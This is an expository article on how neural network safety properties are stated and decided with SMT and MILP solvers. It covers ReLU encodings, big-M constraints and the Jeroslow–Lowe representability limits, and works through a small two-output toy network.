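# Stating neural network safety properties in SMT and MILP

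## What do SMT and MILP verifiers decide?

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a trained network meets a stated requirement on every input in a given set, even if the set is infinite. Testing checks only some of those inputs. Someone must first write down the requirement, but a full specification is infeasible for most tasks. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, gives the example of recognising cats in images, a task people train networks for because nobody can define it mathematically. Partial requirements are easier to state, such as that a robot's controller never steers right when there is an obstacle on the right, or that a slightly brighter copy of a picture gets the same label as the original.

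A verifier can check such a requirement exactly by translating the network and the requirement into constraints and passing them to a solver. Much of this work has used two kinds of solver. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers decide whether some assignment of values makes a logical formula true, where the formula joins arithmetic statements with "and", "or" and "not". Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) solvers optimise a linear function under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers.

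### A network, a property and a query

A feed-forward network is a function from one list of real numbers to another. Each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's values, adds constants, and applies an activation function to the results. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines the network's function as the composition of its layers' functions. The activation function that matters here is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which maps a number x to max(0, x). It returns positive numbers unchanged (the unit is then active) and turns negative ones into 0 (the unit is inactive). Both pieces are straight lines, so a network of weighted sums and ReLUs is piecewise linear, meaning that its input space splits into regions on each of which the network is a linear function.

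A very small network is enough to show how both formalisms work. It has one input x between −2 and 2, two hidden units and two outputs:

```
h1 = max(0, x)
h2 = max(0, −x)
y1 = h1 + h2
y2 = h1
```

The first output is the absolute value of x, and the second is x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) uses a similar network as its running example, with one input, two hidden ReLUs and a single output that always equals the input.

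A property consists of a set of allowed inputs and a condition on the outputs. Albarghouthi calls these the precondition and postcondition, terms from program verification. For example, one property of the toy network is that the output y1 is at most 2 for every x with −2 ≤ x ≤ 2. This is easy to see once you notice that y1 is |x|. People can't find such a shortcut by looking at a real network, so the solver has to determine whether the property holds from the equations alone.

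"For every" is an awkward thing to ask of a solver that looks for single assignments of values, so verifiers ask the opposite. A property holds for all allowed inputs exactly when no allowed input breaks it. The solver therefore receives the negated property, the query: is there an x between −2 and 2 for which y1 > 2? In symbols, the property has the shape

(precondition ∧ network) ⇒ postcondition

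and the query is

precondition ∧ network ∧ ¬postcondition.

A property is true for all values exactly when the query, its negation, has no solution. A solution to the query is a counterexample, a concrete input that anyone can run through the network to confirm the failure. "Satisfiable" therefore means the property is false, and "unsatisfiable" means it is proved. For the false property "y1 never exceeds y2", the query is y1 > y2, and x = −1 satisfies it because then y1 = 1 and y2 = 0.

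Realistic queries have the same form. Ehlers (2019), in *Safety and Reliability for Learning Systems*, uses a network that takes six numbers about two vehicles, including their relative position and turning radii, and predicts whether the vehicles will collide. The precondition limits the six numbers with linear inequalities. Verifying the property means proving that the network predicts "no collision" for every input within those limits, and falsifying it means finding one such input for which the network predicts a collision.

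### The query as a formula

The usual language for the SMT version is linear real arithmetic. Its basic statements, or atoms, compare a weighted sum of real variables with a constant, as in x ≤ 2 or y1 − h1 − h2 = 0. The weights have to be constants, so x · h1 ≤ 3 does not qualify. The "theory" in SMT fixes what the variables range over, and this can change the answer. Ehlers has a neat example:

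(x + y > 3) ∧ (x ≤ 2) ∧ (y ≤ 2) ∧ (x < 2 ∨ y < 2)

This formula has real solutions, such as x = 2 and y = 1.5, but it has no integer solutions, because only x = y = 2 gives a large enough sum and the last bracket excludes it.

A conjunction of linear atoms describes a convex region. Each inequality keeps one side of a flat boundary, the region is whatever lies on the right side of all of them, and the straight line between any two of its points stays inside. A ReLU does not fit into such a region. The points (−2, 0) and (2, 2) both lie on the graph of h1 = max(0, x), but their midpoint (0, 1) does not, because max(0, 0) is 0. No conjunction of linear atoms over x and h1 can describe the unit, and the formula needs an "or":

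(x > 0 ∧ h1 = x) ∨ (x ≤ 0 ∧ h1 = 0)

This shape, an "or" of several "and" groups, is disjunctive normal form (DNF). Each group describes one convex region, and the "or" takes their union. Bollig encodes ReLUs this way. Albarghouthi prefers two implications, "if x > 0 then h1 = x" and "if x ≤ 0 then h1 = 0". Since "if A then B" means "not A, or B", the implications amount to

(x ≤ 0 ∨ h1 = x) ∧ (x > 0 ∨ h1 = 0)

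which is an "and" of several "or" groups, or conjunctive normal form (CNF). Each group is a clause. The two formulas have exactly the same solutions. DNF lists the cases for a human reader, and CNF is the form that the Boolean engine inside an SMT solver expects.

The whole query for the toy network is then:

```
  −2 ≤ x  ∧  x ≤ 2
∧ ((x > 0 ∧ h1 = x)  ∨ (x ≤ 0 ∧ h1 = 0))
∧ ((x < 0 ∧ h2 = −x) ∨ (x ≥ 0 ∧ h2 = 0))
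∧ y1 = h1 + h2  ∧  y2 = h1
∧ y1 > 2
```

The top line is the precondition, the bottom line is the negated postcondition, and the lines between them encode the network. A bigger network adds more lines of the same two kinds, and Albarghouthi notes that the length of the network's encoding grows linearly with the number of nodes and edges. The translation is also exact, meaning that all runs of the network, and only those, satisfy the middle lines.

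### The same query as a mixed-integer program

The constraints of a linear program all hold at once, so they describe a convex region and leave no room for an "or". MILP recovers the two cases of a ReLU with a binary variable, one that can only be 0 or 1. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, give the constraints for a unit whose input has a known negative lower bound and a known positive upper bound. For h1, with bounds −2 and 2 and a binary variable a, they come to:

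```
h1 ≥ 0
h1 ≥ x
h1 ≤ 2a
h1 ≤ x + 2(1 − a)
```

If a = 1, the last line becomes h1 ≤ x, which together with h1 ≥ x gives h1 = x. Since h1 cannot be negative, x cannot be either, so this is the active case. The third line becomes h1 ≤ 2, which holds anyway. If a = 0, the third line becomes h1 ≤ 0, so h1 = 0, and h1 ≥ x then requires x ≤ 0. This is the inactive case, and the last line becomes 0 ≤ x + 2, which also holds anyway. At x = 0, a can take either value.

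The third and fourth lines are big-M constraints. The binary variable switches each of them on or off, and the constant M must be large enough that a constraint has no effect when switched off. Writing h1 ≤ a in place of h1 ≤ 2a, for example, would silently exclude every input above 1, and a "proof" from the resulting program would cover only part of the input set. MILP encodings of this kind therefore depend on bounds for every ReLU's input, which the verifier has to compute beforehand.

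The second hidden unit gets the same four constraints, with −x in place of x and its own binary variable b. The constraints −2 ≤ x ≤ 2, y1 = h1 + h2 and y2 = h1 complete the network. A MILP has no strict inequalities, so instead of adding y1 > 2 as a constraint, one maximises y1 and compares the result with 2. The maximum is 2, at x = 2 and x = −2, so no allowed input gives y1 > 2. If the constraint were y1 ≥ 2, the solver would accept x = 2 as a solution, even though that input does not violate the property.

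Some units can be written as a single linear equation in both formalisms, with no "or" in SMT and no binary variable in MILP. If the allowed inputs ran from 0.5 to 2, x would always be positive, so h1 would equal x and h2 would be 0. Tjeng and colleagues call units like h1 *stably active* and units like h2 *stably inactive*.

### How each engine searches

Fixing every ReLU as active or inactive leaves a conjunction of linear constraints, which the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, decides quickly in practice. The difficulty is that n ReLUs can be fixed in 2ⁿ ways. SMT and MILP solvers are both designed to check far fewer combinations.

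An SMT solver has two main components. A Boolean engine treats every atom as a true-or-false variable and searches for truth values that satisfy all the clauses. It does no arithmetic, so it may set both x > 0 and x < 0 to true. A theory solver, which for linear real arithmetic can be the simplex method, then checks whether any real numbers are consistent with those truth values. If some are, the query has a solution; otherwise, the solver adds a clause that forbids the failed combination and the Boolean search resumes. This architecture is called DPLL(T), after the four inventors of the underlying Boolean algorithm, with T for the theory.

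On the toy query, a run could start with the Boolean engine trying x > 0. The clause (x ≤ 0 ∨ h1 = x) then forces h1 = x. The engine next tries x < 0, which forces h2 = −x. The theory solver rejects x > 0 together with x < 0, and a new clause rules out that pair. This leaves x ≥ 0 and h2 = 0, so y1 equals x, and y1 > 2 contradicts x ≤ 2. Of the constraints the engine has set, only h1 = x and h2 = 0 contribute to this contradiction, so the engine adds a clause forbidding that pair. It then backs up to x ≤ 0 and h1 = 0. There h2 = −x gives y1 = −x, which is at most 2, and h2 = 0 gives y1 = 0. Both contradict y1 > 2, so no cases remain and the query is unsatisfiable.

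Short clauses make this effective. Albarghouthi's textbook version of the algorithm blocks one complete failed assignment at a time, while modern solvers look for a small part of the assignment that causes the conflict. If a contradiction involves the phases of only three ReLUs, one clause rules out an eighth of all phase combinations, however large the network is.

A MILP solver instead uses branch and bound. It first lets the binary variables take any value between 0 and 1 and solves the resulting linear program. This relaxation admits every real run of the network plus some impossible ones, so its maximum is never below the true one. In Ehlers's pseudocode, the solver then discards the case if the relaxed maximum is no better than a value already found. If the binaries are all whole numbers, the solution is a real run of the network. Otherwise the solver picks a fractional binary and branches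 into one case where it is 0 and one where it is 1. Many solvers also add constraints that cut off fractional solutions without losing any whole-number ones, which is called *branch and cut*.

A single linear program is enough to settle the original question. Adding the two upper limits on h1 gives 2·h1 ≤ x + 2, so h1 is at most (x + 2)/2. Similarly, h2 is at most (2 − x)/2. Their sum is at most 2 whatever x is, so the relaxation alone proves the property.

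It does not always go so well. Narrow the input to −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, ask whether y1 can exceed 1, and leave the constants in the constraints at 2. The true maximum is 1, but the relaxation still allows 2. At x = 0, for instance, it accepts a = b = 0.5 with h1 = h2 = 1, although the real network outputs 0 there. The solver has to branch:

| Values fixed so far | Maximum of y1 in the linear program |
|---|---|
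| none | 2 |
| a = 1 | 1.5 |
| a = 1, b = 0 | 1 |
| a = 1, b = 1 | 0 |
| a = 0 | 1.5 |
| a = 0, b = 1 | 1 |
| a = 0, b = 0 | 0 |

Proving this property of |x| therefore takes seven linear programs in total. If we first recompute the bounds for the narrower input and replace the constant 2 with 1, the first linear program returns 1 and the solver doesn't need to branch. Tjeng and colleagues saw the same effect on a classifier of handwritten digits. When they computed the bounds over the whole input domain instead of the small neighbourhood under test, the mean number of cases that the solver explored rose from 1.91 to 649.63.

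An SMT solver carries clauses from one case to the next, while a MILP solver carries numerical bounds, but verifiers began combining the two approaches early. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) describes a verifier in which a Boolean engine chooses the ReLU phases and learns clauses, while a linear program over a relaxed version of the network rules out partial choices that can't lead to a solution. Tjeng and colleagues point out that Ehlers's relaxation of a single ReLU is the same one a MILP solver gets by letting the binary variable take fractional values.

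### Complete verification

A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it answers every query it accepts with either a proof or a genuine counterexample. Both searches above qualify on ReLU networks, because there are finitely many phase combinations and the linear solver settles each of them. (This concerns the network as a function on real numbers; the rounding in actual computer arithmetic is a separate problem.)

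Incomplete verifiers over-approximate the network's possible outputs, so they sometimes leave a query undecided. The simplest technique passes intervals through the network. On the toy network, it finds that h1 and h2 each lie between 0 and 2, and hence that y1 lies between 0 and 4. These bounds are correct, but they don't settle whether y1 can exceed 2, because the method doesn't account for the fact that h1 and h2 are never positive at the same time. When the method fails to prove a property, the property may be either true or false.

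That definition assumes the verifier has enough time. Tjeng and colleagues observe that under a time limit a complete verifier behaves like an incomplete one and resolves only a fraction of its queries, although a longer limit lets it resolve more. Completeness also depends on an exact encoding of the network. The sigmoid, an S-shaped activation function, has no exact form in linear real arithmetic, so Albarghouthi encodes it by ranges. For an input between 0 and 1, for example, the encoding allows any output from 0.5 to 0.73. Proofs from such an encoding remain valid, but a "counterexample" may be an output that the network never produces.

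### Stating, accepting, solving

When people say that a verifier "can handle" a property, they may mean any of three things, and it pays to keep them apart.

The first question is whether the formalism can state the property. In theory, it can state a wide range of properties. Bollig shows that an algorithm can decide any specification that combines ReLU networks with linear real arithmetic, even one with nested quantifiers such as "for every output there is an input that produces it".

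Verifiers often accept much less than their underlying logic can express. Ehlers's 2017 verifier takes only a conjunction of linear constraints on the inputs and outputs. A user who needs some other Boolean combination has to build it into the network as extra nodes leading to an additional output that is non-negative exactly when the combination holds. Verifiers can also restrict the network. Ehlers reports that Reluplex, the solver of Katz and colleagues, did not directly support units that return the maximum of their inputs, so a user had to imitate each one with multiple ReLUs.

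Whether a verifier finishes depends on how it handles ReLUs. Katz and colleagues report that the plain SMT encoding, which writes every ReLU as an "or", works only for very small networks, because the number of cases grows towards 2ⁿ in practice as well as in theory. Their own solver treats ReLU as a basic relation alongside the linear atoms and splits a unit into its two cases only when it has to. The same properties can be stated either way, since each ReLU relation is shorthand for the two-way "or". But with this solver they proved several properties of networks with 300 ReLUs each, prototypes for the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu.

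## Can SMT and MILP state the same properties?

Both SMT and MILP can express the toy query. Albarghouthi makes the broader claim that satisfiability in linear real arithmetic is equivalent to MILP, but doesn't say in what sense.

SMT and MILP can state the same properties if only the yes/no answers have to match. Both problems are NP-complete, so every SMT formula can be translated into a MILP that is at most polynomially longer and has a solution exactly when the formula does. Every MILP can likewise be translated into a formula. But the solutions to the two problems may be unrelated, because the translation only has to preserve whether a solution exists.

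To state the same property as an SMT formula, a MILP should allow exactly the inputs and outputs that the formula allows, so that its solution is itself a counterexample. By this standard, SMT and MILP can state the same properties on a bounded domain with non-strict inequalities, but not if you drop either condition.

### Bounded domains

*Mixed Integer Linear Programming Formulation Techniques* (Vielma, 2012) defines when a MILP describes a set. The constraints may use auxiliary variables, continuous or integer, in addition to the variables x of interest. The constraints are a formulation of a set S if x belongs to S exactly when some values of the auxiliary variables satisfy them together with x. A set with such a formulation is *MILP-representable*. In the toy network, the four constraints on h1 are a formulation of the ReLU's graph between −2 and 2, with the binary a as the auxiliary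 variable.

The translation from a formula to a MILP starts with a quantifier-free formula that has no strict inequalities after every "not" is pushed inward to the atoms. This step can reveal strict inequalities, since "not y ≤ 1" becomes y > 1. In disjunctive normal form, each group is a conjunction of non-strict linear inequalities and describes a polyhedron. On a bounded domain, each group describes a polytope (a bounded polyhedron), so the formula describes a finite union of polytopes. The normal form may be exponentially longer than the original formula, but this argument only requires that it exist.

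Now let polytope i consist of the points with Aᵢx ≤ bᵢ, leaving out any empty ones. Each polytope gets a binary variable zᵢ and its own copy xⁱ of the point:

```
x = x¹ + x² + … + xᵏ
Aᵢ xⁱ ≤ bᵢ zᵢ          for i = 1, …, k
z₁ + z₂ + … + zₖ = 1
```

The last line selects one polytope, whose copy of x must lie inside it. Every other copy satisfies Aⱼxʲ ≤ 0, which forces it to be 0, because a nonzero solution would give a direction in which polytope j extends forever, and polytope j is bounded. So x equals the selected polytope's copy. For an output y that must lie in [0, 1] or [2, 3], the constraints reduce to y = u + v, 0 ≤ u ≤ z and 2(1 − z) ≤ v ≤ 3(1 − z), with a single binary z.

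The same holds for a whole network. Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* that each of its linear pieces is a polyhedron. Over a bounded set of inputs, the network's graph is a finite union of polytopes, and it remains one when linear conditions on the inputs and outputs are added. Tjeng and colleagues accordingly require a bounded input domain made of polyhedra and a property that joins linear conditions with "and" or "or".

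In the other direction, fix the integer variables of a MILP. If they are bounded, there are finitely many ways to do this, and each leaves a polyhedron over the real variables. Fourier–Motzkin elimination then removes the continuous auxiliary variables one at a time, by pairing each lower bound on a variable with each upper bound, and the result is again a polyhedron. For the toy ReLU, a = 1 leaves the segment from (0, 0) to (2, 2), and a = 0 leaves the segment from (−2, 0) to (0, 0). The corresponding formula is

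(0 ≤ x ≤ 2 ∧ h1 = x) ∨ (−2 ≤ x ≤ 0 ∧ h1 = 0).

*Mixed-integer bilevel representability* (Basu, Ryan and Sankaranarayanan, 2018) proves the general result that the bounded MILP-representable sets are exactly the bounded finite unions of polyhedra. This includes sets whose formulation uses auxiliary integers with no bounds of their own.

The integer variables are unavoidable. *Regularity in mixed-integer convex representability* (Lubin, Zadik and Vielma, 2017) shows that if a set contains w points and no midpoint between two of them lies in the set, every formulation needs at least log₂ w integer variables. In the proof, d integer variables allow 2ᵈ patterns of odd and even values, so among more than 2ᵈ points, some two share a pattern. Averaging those two solutions keeps the integer variables whole, and linear constraints that hold at both points also hold at their midpoint, so the midpoint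 would be in the set. A ReLU's graph therefore needs at least one integer variable, and a condition such as "the output is 0, 1, 3 or 7" needs at least two.

### The Jeroslow–Lowe theorem

For unbounded sets, the answer comes from a theorem that Jeroslow and Lowe proved in 1984. Basu, Martin and colleagues (2017), in *Mixed-integer linear representability, disjunctions, and Chvátal functions*, state it as follows. A set S in n-dimensional space is representable by a MILP with rational coefficients if and only if there are rational polytopes P₁, …, Pₖ and integer vectors r₁, …, rₜ such that

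S = (P₁ ∪ … ∪ Pₖ) + intcone{r₁, …, rₜ}.

The integer cone, intcone{r₁, …, rₜ}, is the set of all sums λ₁r₁ + … + λₜrₜ with non-negative whole numbers λ₁, …, λₜ. Adding each of these vectors to each point of the union gives S, which therefore consists of finitely many bounded shapes repeated in whole-number steps along r₁, …, rₜ.

The half-line y ≥ 0, for example, is the interval [0, 1] with the step 1, since the shifted copies [1, 2], [2, 3] and so on cover the rest. The set of all integers is the single point 0 with the steps 1 and −1. A bounded set allows only the zero step, so it is a finite union of polytopes, as before.

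Every step applies to every polytope, so a MILP that describes a set with one piece unbounded in one direction and another piece unbounded in a different direction must also allow combinations of the two directions.

### A ReLU with no bounds on its input

The SMT formula for a ReLU, h = max(0, x), contains no bounds and is correct for every real x. Its solutions (x, h) form a graph G consisting of two rays from the origin, in the directions (−1, 0) and (1, 1).

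Suppose that a rational MILP described G. The polytopes in the theorem are bounded, so the steps have to reach arbitrarily far along both rays. If you start at a point of one of the polytopes and repeat the same step, you must stay on G forever, which is only possible if the step points along one of the rays. Every non-zero step is therefore a positive multiple of (−1, 0) or of (1, 1), and both kinds must occur. Let m·(−1, 0) and n·(1, 1) be one of each, with m and n positive whole numbers. The theorem allows any combination, so take the leftward step n times and the diagonal step m times:

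n·m·(−1, 0) + m·n·(1, 1) = (0, mn).

If a rational MILP had G as its solution set, moving straight up by mn from a point on G would lead to another point on G. But G is the graph of a function and has only one point above each x, so no rational MILP has G as its solution set.

The big-M encoding has the same problem. In the constraint h ≤ x + M(1 − a), M would have to be at least −x, and no constant is large enough for every x. By the theorem, no other MILP encoding would work either. The 2018 paper by Basu and colleagues uses the same argument on two crossing lines, y = x and y = −x, whose directions (1, 1) and (−1, 1) also add up to a vertical step. A MILP can describe either line alone, or either half of the ReLU's graph, but not both lines together or both halves together.

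Other optimisation formalisms don't have this limit. For every real x, h = ReLU(x) is the only value that satisfies h ≥ 0, h − x ≥ 0 and h·(h − x) = 0. The last condition is a complementarity constraint, which requires at least one of two non-negative quantities to be zero. In the same paper, Basu and colleagues prove that linear and complementarity constraints together describe exactly the finite unions of polyhedra, bounded or not. Quantifier-free linear formulas without strict inequalities describe the same sets, so this formalism matches them better than MILP does.

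Lubin and colleagues keep the binary variables and allow convex non-linear constraints instead. Applied to a ReLU, their construction gives

```
x = u − v,   h = u,   u ≥ 0,   v ≥ 0,   t ≥ 0
u² ≤ a·t,   v² ≤ (1 − a)·t
```

with a binary. If a = 1, then v = 0 and h = x; if a = 0, then u = 0 and h = 0. The variable t can grow as large as necessary, so it replaces the fixed constant M. They warn that the squared terms can cause computational difficulties in practice.

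This limit does not affect most safety properties, because their inputs are sensor readings or pixel values with known ranges, which give bounds for every ReLU in the network. It matters for properties that cover all real inputs, but MILP can still determine whether such a property holds. If a linear formula with rational coefficients has a solution, it has one whose numbers are not much longer than the formula itself. One can therefore compute a box large enough to contain a solution if there is one, and restrict the MILP to that box.

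For the toy network, the box is small. Suppose the property is that y2 never exceeds y1 for any real x. The network has no bias terms, so multiplying x by a positive number multiplies both outputs by the same number. Any violation can therefore be scaled down to one between −1 and 1, and a single MILP on that interval covers all real inputs. In general, the guaranteed box can be exponentially large, which makes M too large to be practical.

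MILP can also describe some sets that linear real arithmetic cannot. The set of all integers is not a finite union of polyhedra, because one of the polyhedra would have to contain infinitely many integers and therefore the fractions between them. On a bounded domain, the difference is only convenience. If a pixel can take the values 0/255, 1/255, …, 255/255, a MILP needs one integer variable k between 0 and 255 and the equation x = k/255. A formula over the reals needs either one 256-way disjunction or eight two-way disjunctions, one for each binary digit of k. SMT solvers also have theories with integer variables, so they can state x = k/255 directly.

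### Strict inequalities and negation

A set is closed if it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its points. The Jeroslow–Lowe theorem implies that rational MILPs describe only closed sets. A convergent sequence is bounded, and only finitely many of the shifted polytopes intersect any bounded region, because the shifts are integer vectors. One of these polytopes therefore contains infinitely many points of the sequence. Since a polytope is closed, it also contains the limit.

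A rational MILP can describe only closed sets. The set y < 1 is not closed, because it contains 0.9, 0.99, 0.999, … but not their limit 1, so no rational MILP describes it exactly. The same goes for y ≠ 1, which linear real arithmetic expresses as y < 1 ∨ y > 1. With irrational coefficients, an MILP can describe a set that isn't closed, such as the numbers y = √2·m − n with m and n integers and 0 ≤ y ≤ 1. These numbers come arbitrarily close to every point of the interval without filling it. Lubin and colleagues obtain a set of this kind even from rational data, by using convex constraints instead of linear ones.

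Closedness matters for verification because the solver receives the negation of the property. The property y ≤ 2 is closed, but its query y > 2 is not, so a MILP cannot state that query exactly. A MILP can exactly state y ≥ 2, the query for the property y < 2. An engineer would hardly care which of the two limits goes into the requirement.

A quantifier-free formula in linear real arithmetic describes a finite union of regions, each with flat boundaries that may or may not belong to the region. Negating the formula gives another of the same kind.

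| Operation on describable sets | Linear real arithmetic | Rational MILP |
|---|---|---|
| and | always describable | always describable |
| or | always describable | if all the sets are bounded; otherwise not always |
| not | always describable | only for the empty set and the whole space |

The last entry follows from closedness, since the complement of a closed set is open, and only the empty set and the whole space are both open and closed.

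On bounded domains, MILP can handle strict inequalities by using an objective, as it did for y1 > 2 in the toy query. If a query has several strict inequalities, such as y1 > 1 ∧ y2 > 1, one adds a margin t, writes y1 ≥ 1 + t and y2 ≥ 1 + t, and maximises t. In exact arithmetic, the query has a solution if and only if the maximum is positive, but solvers that round their numbers need more care.

Without that step, the MILP encodes a slightly different property. In the robustness query of Tjeng and colleagues, an input counts as misclassified if another label scores strictly higher than the true label. With a non-strict constraint, a tie also counts as a misclassification.

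### What other theories add

SMT formulas can use theories other than linear arithmetic, and can combine them. Albarghouthi calls the two problems equivalent but gives this as a reason not to simply use a MILP solver. Bit-vectors, which are sequences of a fixed number of bits, model the arithmetic of physical hardware. This matters because deployed networks compute with floating-point, fixed-point or integer numbers instead of real numbers. A theory of arrays has atoms such as a[10] = x. A theory of strings has concatenation, so a single formula can cover a network together with the program that parses text for it.

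Combining theories takes some machinery, because each theory has its own solver. Suppose a program keeps sensor readings in an array a and passes two of them, u and v, to a network:

i ≤ j ∧ j ≤ i ∧ u = a[i] ∧ v = a[j] ∧ u − v > 0

Neither solver can show alone that the formula is unsatisfiable, because the arithmetic solver has no rules for arrays and the array solver has none for inequalities. From the first two atoms, the arithmetic solver derives i = j and passes this equation to the array solver. The array solver then derives u = v, because equal positions hold equal values, and passes that back. Since u = v contradicts u − v > 0, the formula is unsatisfiable. The Nelson–Oppen method, the classic way to combine theories, is based on this exchange of equations.

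A MILP can also state properties over bit-vectors, because a fixed number of bits has finitely many possible values, and any finite set of points is a finite union of (very small) polytopes. A MILP can even imitate the circuit gate by gate. For binary variables p and q, the constraints r ≤ p, r ≤ q and r ≥ p + q − 1 make the binary r equal to "p and q", while 1 − p is "not p", and these two gates suffice for any circuit. In SMT, the sum of two 32-bit numbers is instead a single bit-vector term, for which the solver has dedicated procedures. But Albarghouthi notes that machine arithmetic is harder to solve in practice than linear real arithmetic, which is why most verifiers use real arithmetic.

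With strings of unlimited length or non-linear arithmetic, SMT can state properties that MILP cannot. For example, the curve y = x² for x between 0 and 1 is bounded and closed, but it is not a finite union of polytopes, so no rational MILP describes it. Some SMT theories include y = x² as an ordinary atom, although they are much harder to decide.

### What an objective adds

Some safety questions ask for a number. The best-known example is the smallest adversarial change, or minimum adversarial distortion: how little does one have to change a correctly classified input before the network gives it a wrong label? Tjeng and colleagues write this as one optimisation problem. For an original input x and a changed input x′, it is

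```
minimise    ε
subject to  −ε ≤ x′ᵢ − xᵢ ≤ ε     for every input i
            x′ is a valid input
            the network's constraints hold for x′
            the network misclassifies x′
```

Here ε is the largest change to any single input, known as the ℓ∞ distance. One can also minimise the sum of the absolute changes (ℓ1) or the ordinary Euclidean distance (ℓ2), and neither needs extra integer variables. The ℓ2 version needs a solver that accepts a quadratic objective, which a pure MILP does not allow.

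Suppose an alarm on the toy network goes off when y1 ≥ 1, and the starting input is x = 0.3. Since y1 = |x|, the nearest input that sets off the alarm is x′ = 1, so the MILP returns a distance of 0.7.

A plain SMT solver can only determine whether some input within a given ε sets off the alarm. If the answer is yes for one ε, it is yes for every larger one, so repeatedly halving an interval narrows down the smallest ε that sets off the alarm. Starting from [0, 1], the answers are no at 0.5, yes at 0.75, no at 0.625 and no at 0.6875. After ten queries, the threshold lies between about 0.6992 and 0.7002, an interval 1/1024 wide. Ten more queries would shrink the interval to about a millionth. Each query contains the whole network again, with only ε changed.

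Some measures of robustness can be computed without finding the minimum. One is a classifier's *adversarial accuracy*, the fraction of test inputs whose label stays the same under every change up to a fixed size. Computing it takes one yes/no query per input. For one classifier of handwritten digits and changes of at most 0.1 per pixel, Tjeng and colleagues found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test images and proved that the rest have none. Their verifier uses MILP, but an SMT solver could in principle answer the same queries.

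### Optimisation modulo theories

Optimisation modulo theories (OMT) is the SMT counterpart to a MILP's objective. Its input is an SMT formula and an expression to minimise or maximise. The solvers Z3 and OptiMathSAT support OMT.

A basic OMT algorithm needs only a small change to the search in an SMT solver. When the Boolean engine finds truth values for the atoms that are consistent in the theory solver, those values define a convex region. An SMT solver would return any point in that region, but an OMT solver uses the simplex method to find the smallest value of the objective there, adds an atom requiring a smaller value, and continues the search. When the formula becomes unsatisfiable, the last value found is the minimum.

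In the alarm example, suppose the search first tries x′ ≤ 0. There y1 = −x′, so the nearest input that sets off the alarm is −1, at a distance of 1.3. The solver adds ε < 1.3 and continues with x′ > 0, where the nearest input is 1, at a distance of 0.7. It adds ε < 0.7, finds no further solution and returns exactly 0.7. This took three rounds, while ten halvings gave only an approximation. The number of rounds depends on how many regions improve on the best value so far, not on the desired precision. But n ReLUs can create up to 2ⁿ regions, so a solver may mix in halving steps to rule out many of them at once.

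OMT also keeps the strict inequalities of SMT. If the alarm goes off only when y1 > 1, there is no smallest change that sets it off. A change of 0.71 or 0.7001 is enough, but 0.7 is not. Z3 reports the result as 0.7 plus an infinitesimal. The closest MILP uses y1 ≥ 1 and returns 0.7 with the input x′ = 1, which does not set off the alarm.

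## How does each formalism state "or"?

The toy query y1 > 2 is a single atom. Many safety requirements rule out several separate combinations of outputs, and their queries need an "or". Suppose the toy network's outputs must never fall into either of these two groups:

```
group 1:  y1 ≥ 1.5   ∧  y2 ≤ 0.5
group 2:  y1 ≤ 0.25  ∧  y2 ≥ 0.5
```

The query is satisfied if any x between −2 and 2 gives outputs in group 1 or group 2. The input x = −2 gives y1 = 2 and y2 = 0, which is in group 1, so the property is false. No input reaches group 2, because y1 − y2 equals h2, which is never negative, so y1 can't be 0.25 or less while y2 is 0.5 or more.

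### Writing the formula as it stands

In SMT, the user replaces the last line of the toy query with

(y1 ≥ 1.5 ∧ y2 ≤ 0.5) ∨ (y1 ≤ 0.25 ∧ y2 ≥ 0.5)

and leaves the rest alone. The Boolean engine needs clauses, so the solver converts this line. Multiplying out the brackets gives four clauses, each with one atom from each group, but the number of clauses then grows exponentially with the number of groups. Solvers avoid this by introducing a new Boolean variable for each group, here g1 and g2:

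```
g1 ∨ g2
¬g1 ∨ (y1 ≥ 1.5)      ¬g1 ∨ (y2 ≤ 0.5)
¬g2 ∨ (y1 ≤ 0.25)     ¬g2 ∨ (y2 ≥ 0.5)
```

The top clause requires at least one group to be chosen, and each remaining clause requires one atom to be true if its group is chosen. Encoding k groups of s atoms this way takes only ks + 1 clauses.

Suppose the engine tries g2 first. Then y1 ≤ 0.25 and y2 ≥ 0.5, so h2 = y1 − y2 is at most −0.25. The theory solver finds a contradiction in both cases of h2's ReLU, and from these two conflicts the engine learns the clause ¬g2. This clause rules out group 2 for the rest of the search, whichever case of the other ReLU the engine tries later. With g1, the engine soon reaches x ≤ 0 and h2 = −x, where x = −2 is a solution.

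### Asking one query per group

A solver that accepts only conjunctions can check the property in two runs, one with the atoms of group 1 and one with those of group 2. The property holds if both queries are unsatisfiable, and a solution to either one is a counterexample. Here the group 1 query has a solution, such as x = −2, and the group 2 query is unsatisfiable.

Separate queries can be easy to solve because each one starts with more information. When Ehlers's 2017 verifier computes bounds, it uses this information by adding the query's constraints to its linear relaxation of the network, then minimising and maximising each variable in turn. This can give tighter bounds than the network alone. Ehlers notes that one can repeat the process, since tighter bounds give a tighter relaxation.

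In the query for group 1, h1 = y2 is at most 0.5 and y1 is at least 1.5, so h2 = y1 − h1 is at least 1. The relaxation also contains h2 ≤ (2 − x)/2, so x ≤ 0. These bounds make h1 stably inactive and h2 stably active, so the solver doesn't have to split any ReLU. The linear program for group 2 is infeasible straight away because it contains h2 ≥ 0.

The drawback is that every query repeats the whole network, and a solver that starts afresh for each group can't reuse the clauses it learned for another. This matters little when the "or" has two groups but a great deal when it has thousands.

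### Big-M constraints

In a MILP, each group gets a binary variable, and big-M constraints switch the group's atoms on and off. This requires bounds on the outputs. Both y1 and y2 lie between 0 and 2, so the constraints are:

```
d1 + d2 ≥ 1
y1 ≥ 1.5  − 1.5 (1 − d1)
y2 ≤ 0.5  + 1.5 (1 − d1)
y1 ≤ 0.25 + 1.75(1 − d2)
y2 ≥ 0.5  − 0.5 (1 − d2)
```

If d1 = 1, the second and third lines are the atoms of group 1. If d1 = 0, they become y1 ≥ 0 and y2 ≤ 2, which hold anyway. Each of the five lines corresponds to one of the five SMT clauses, with d1 and d2 in place of g1 and g2.

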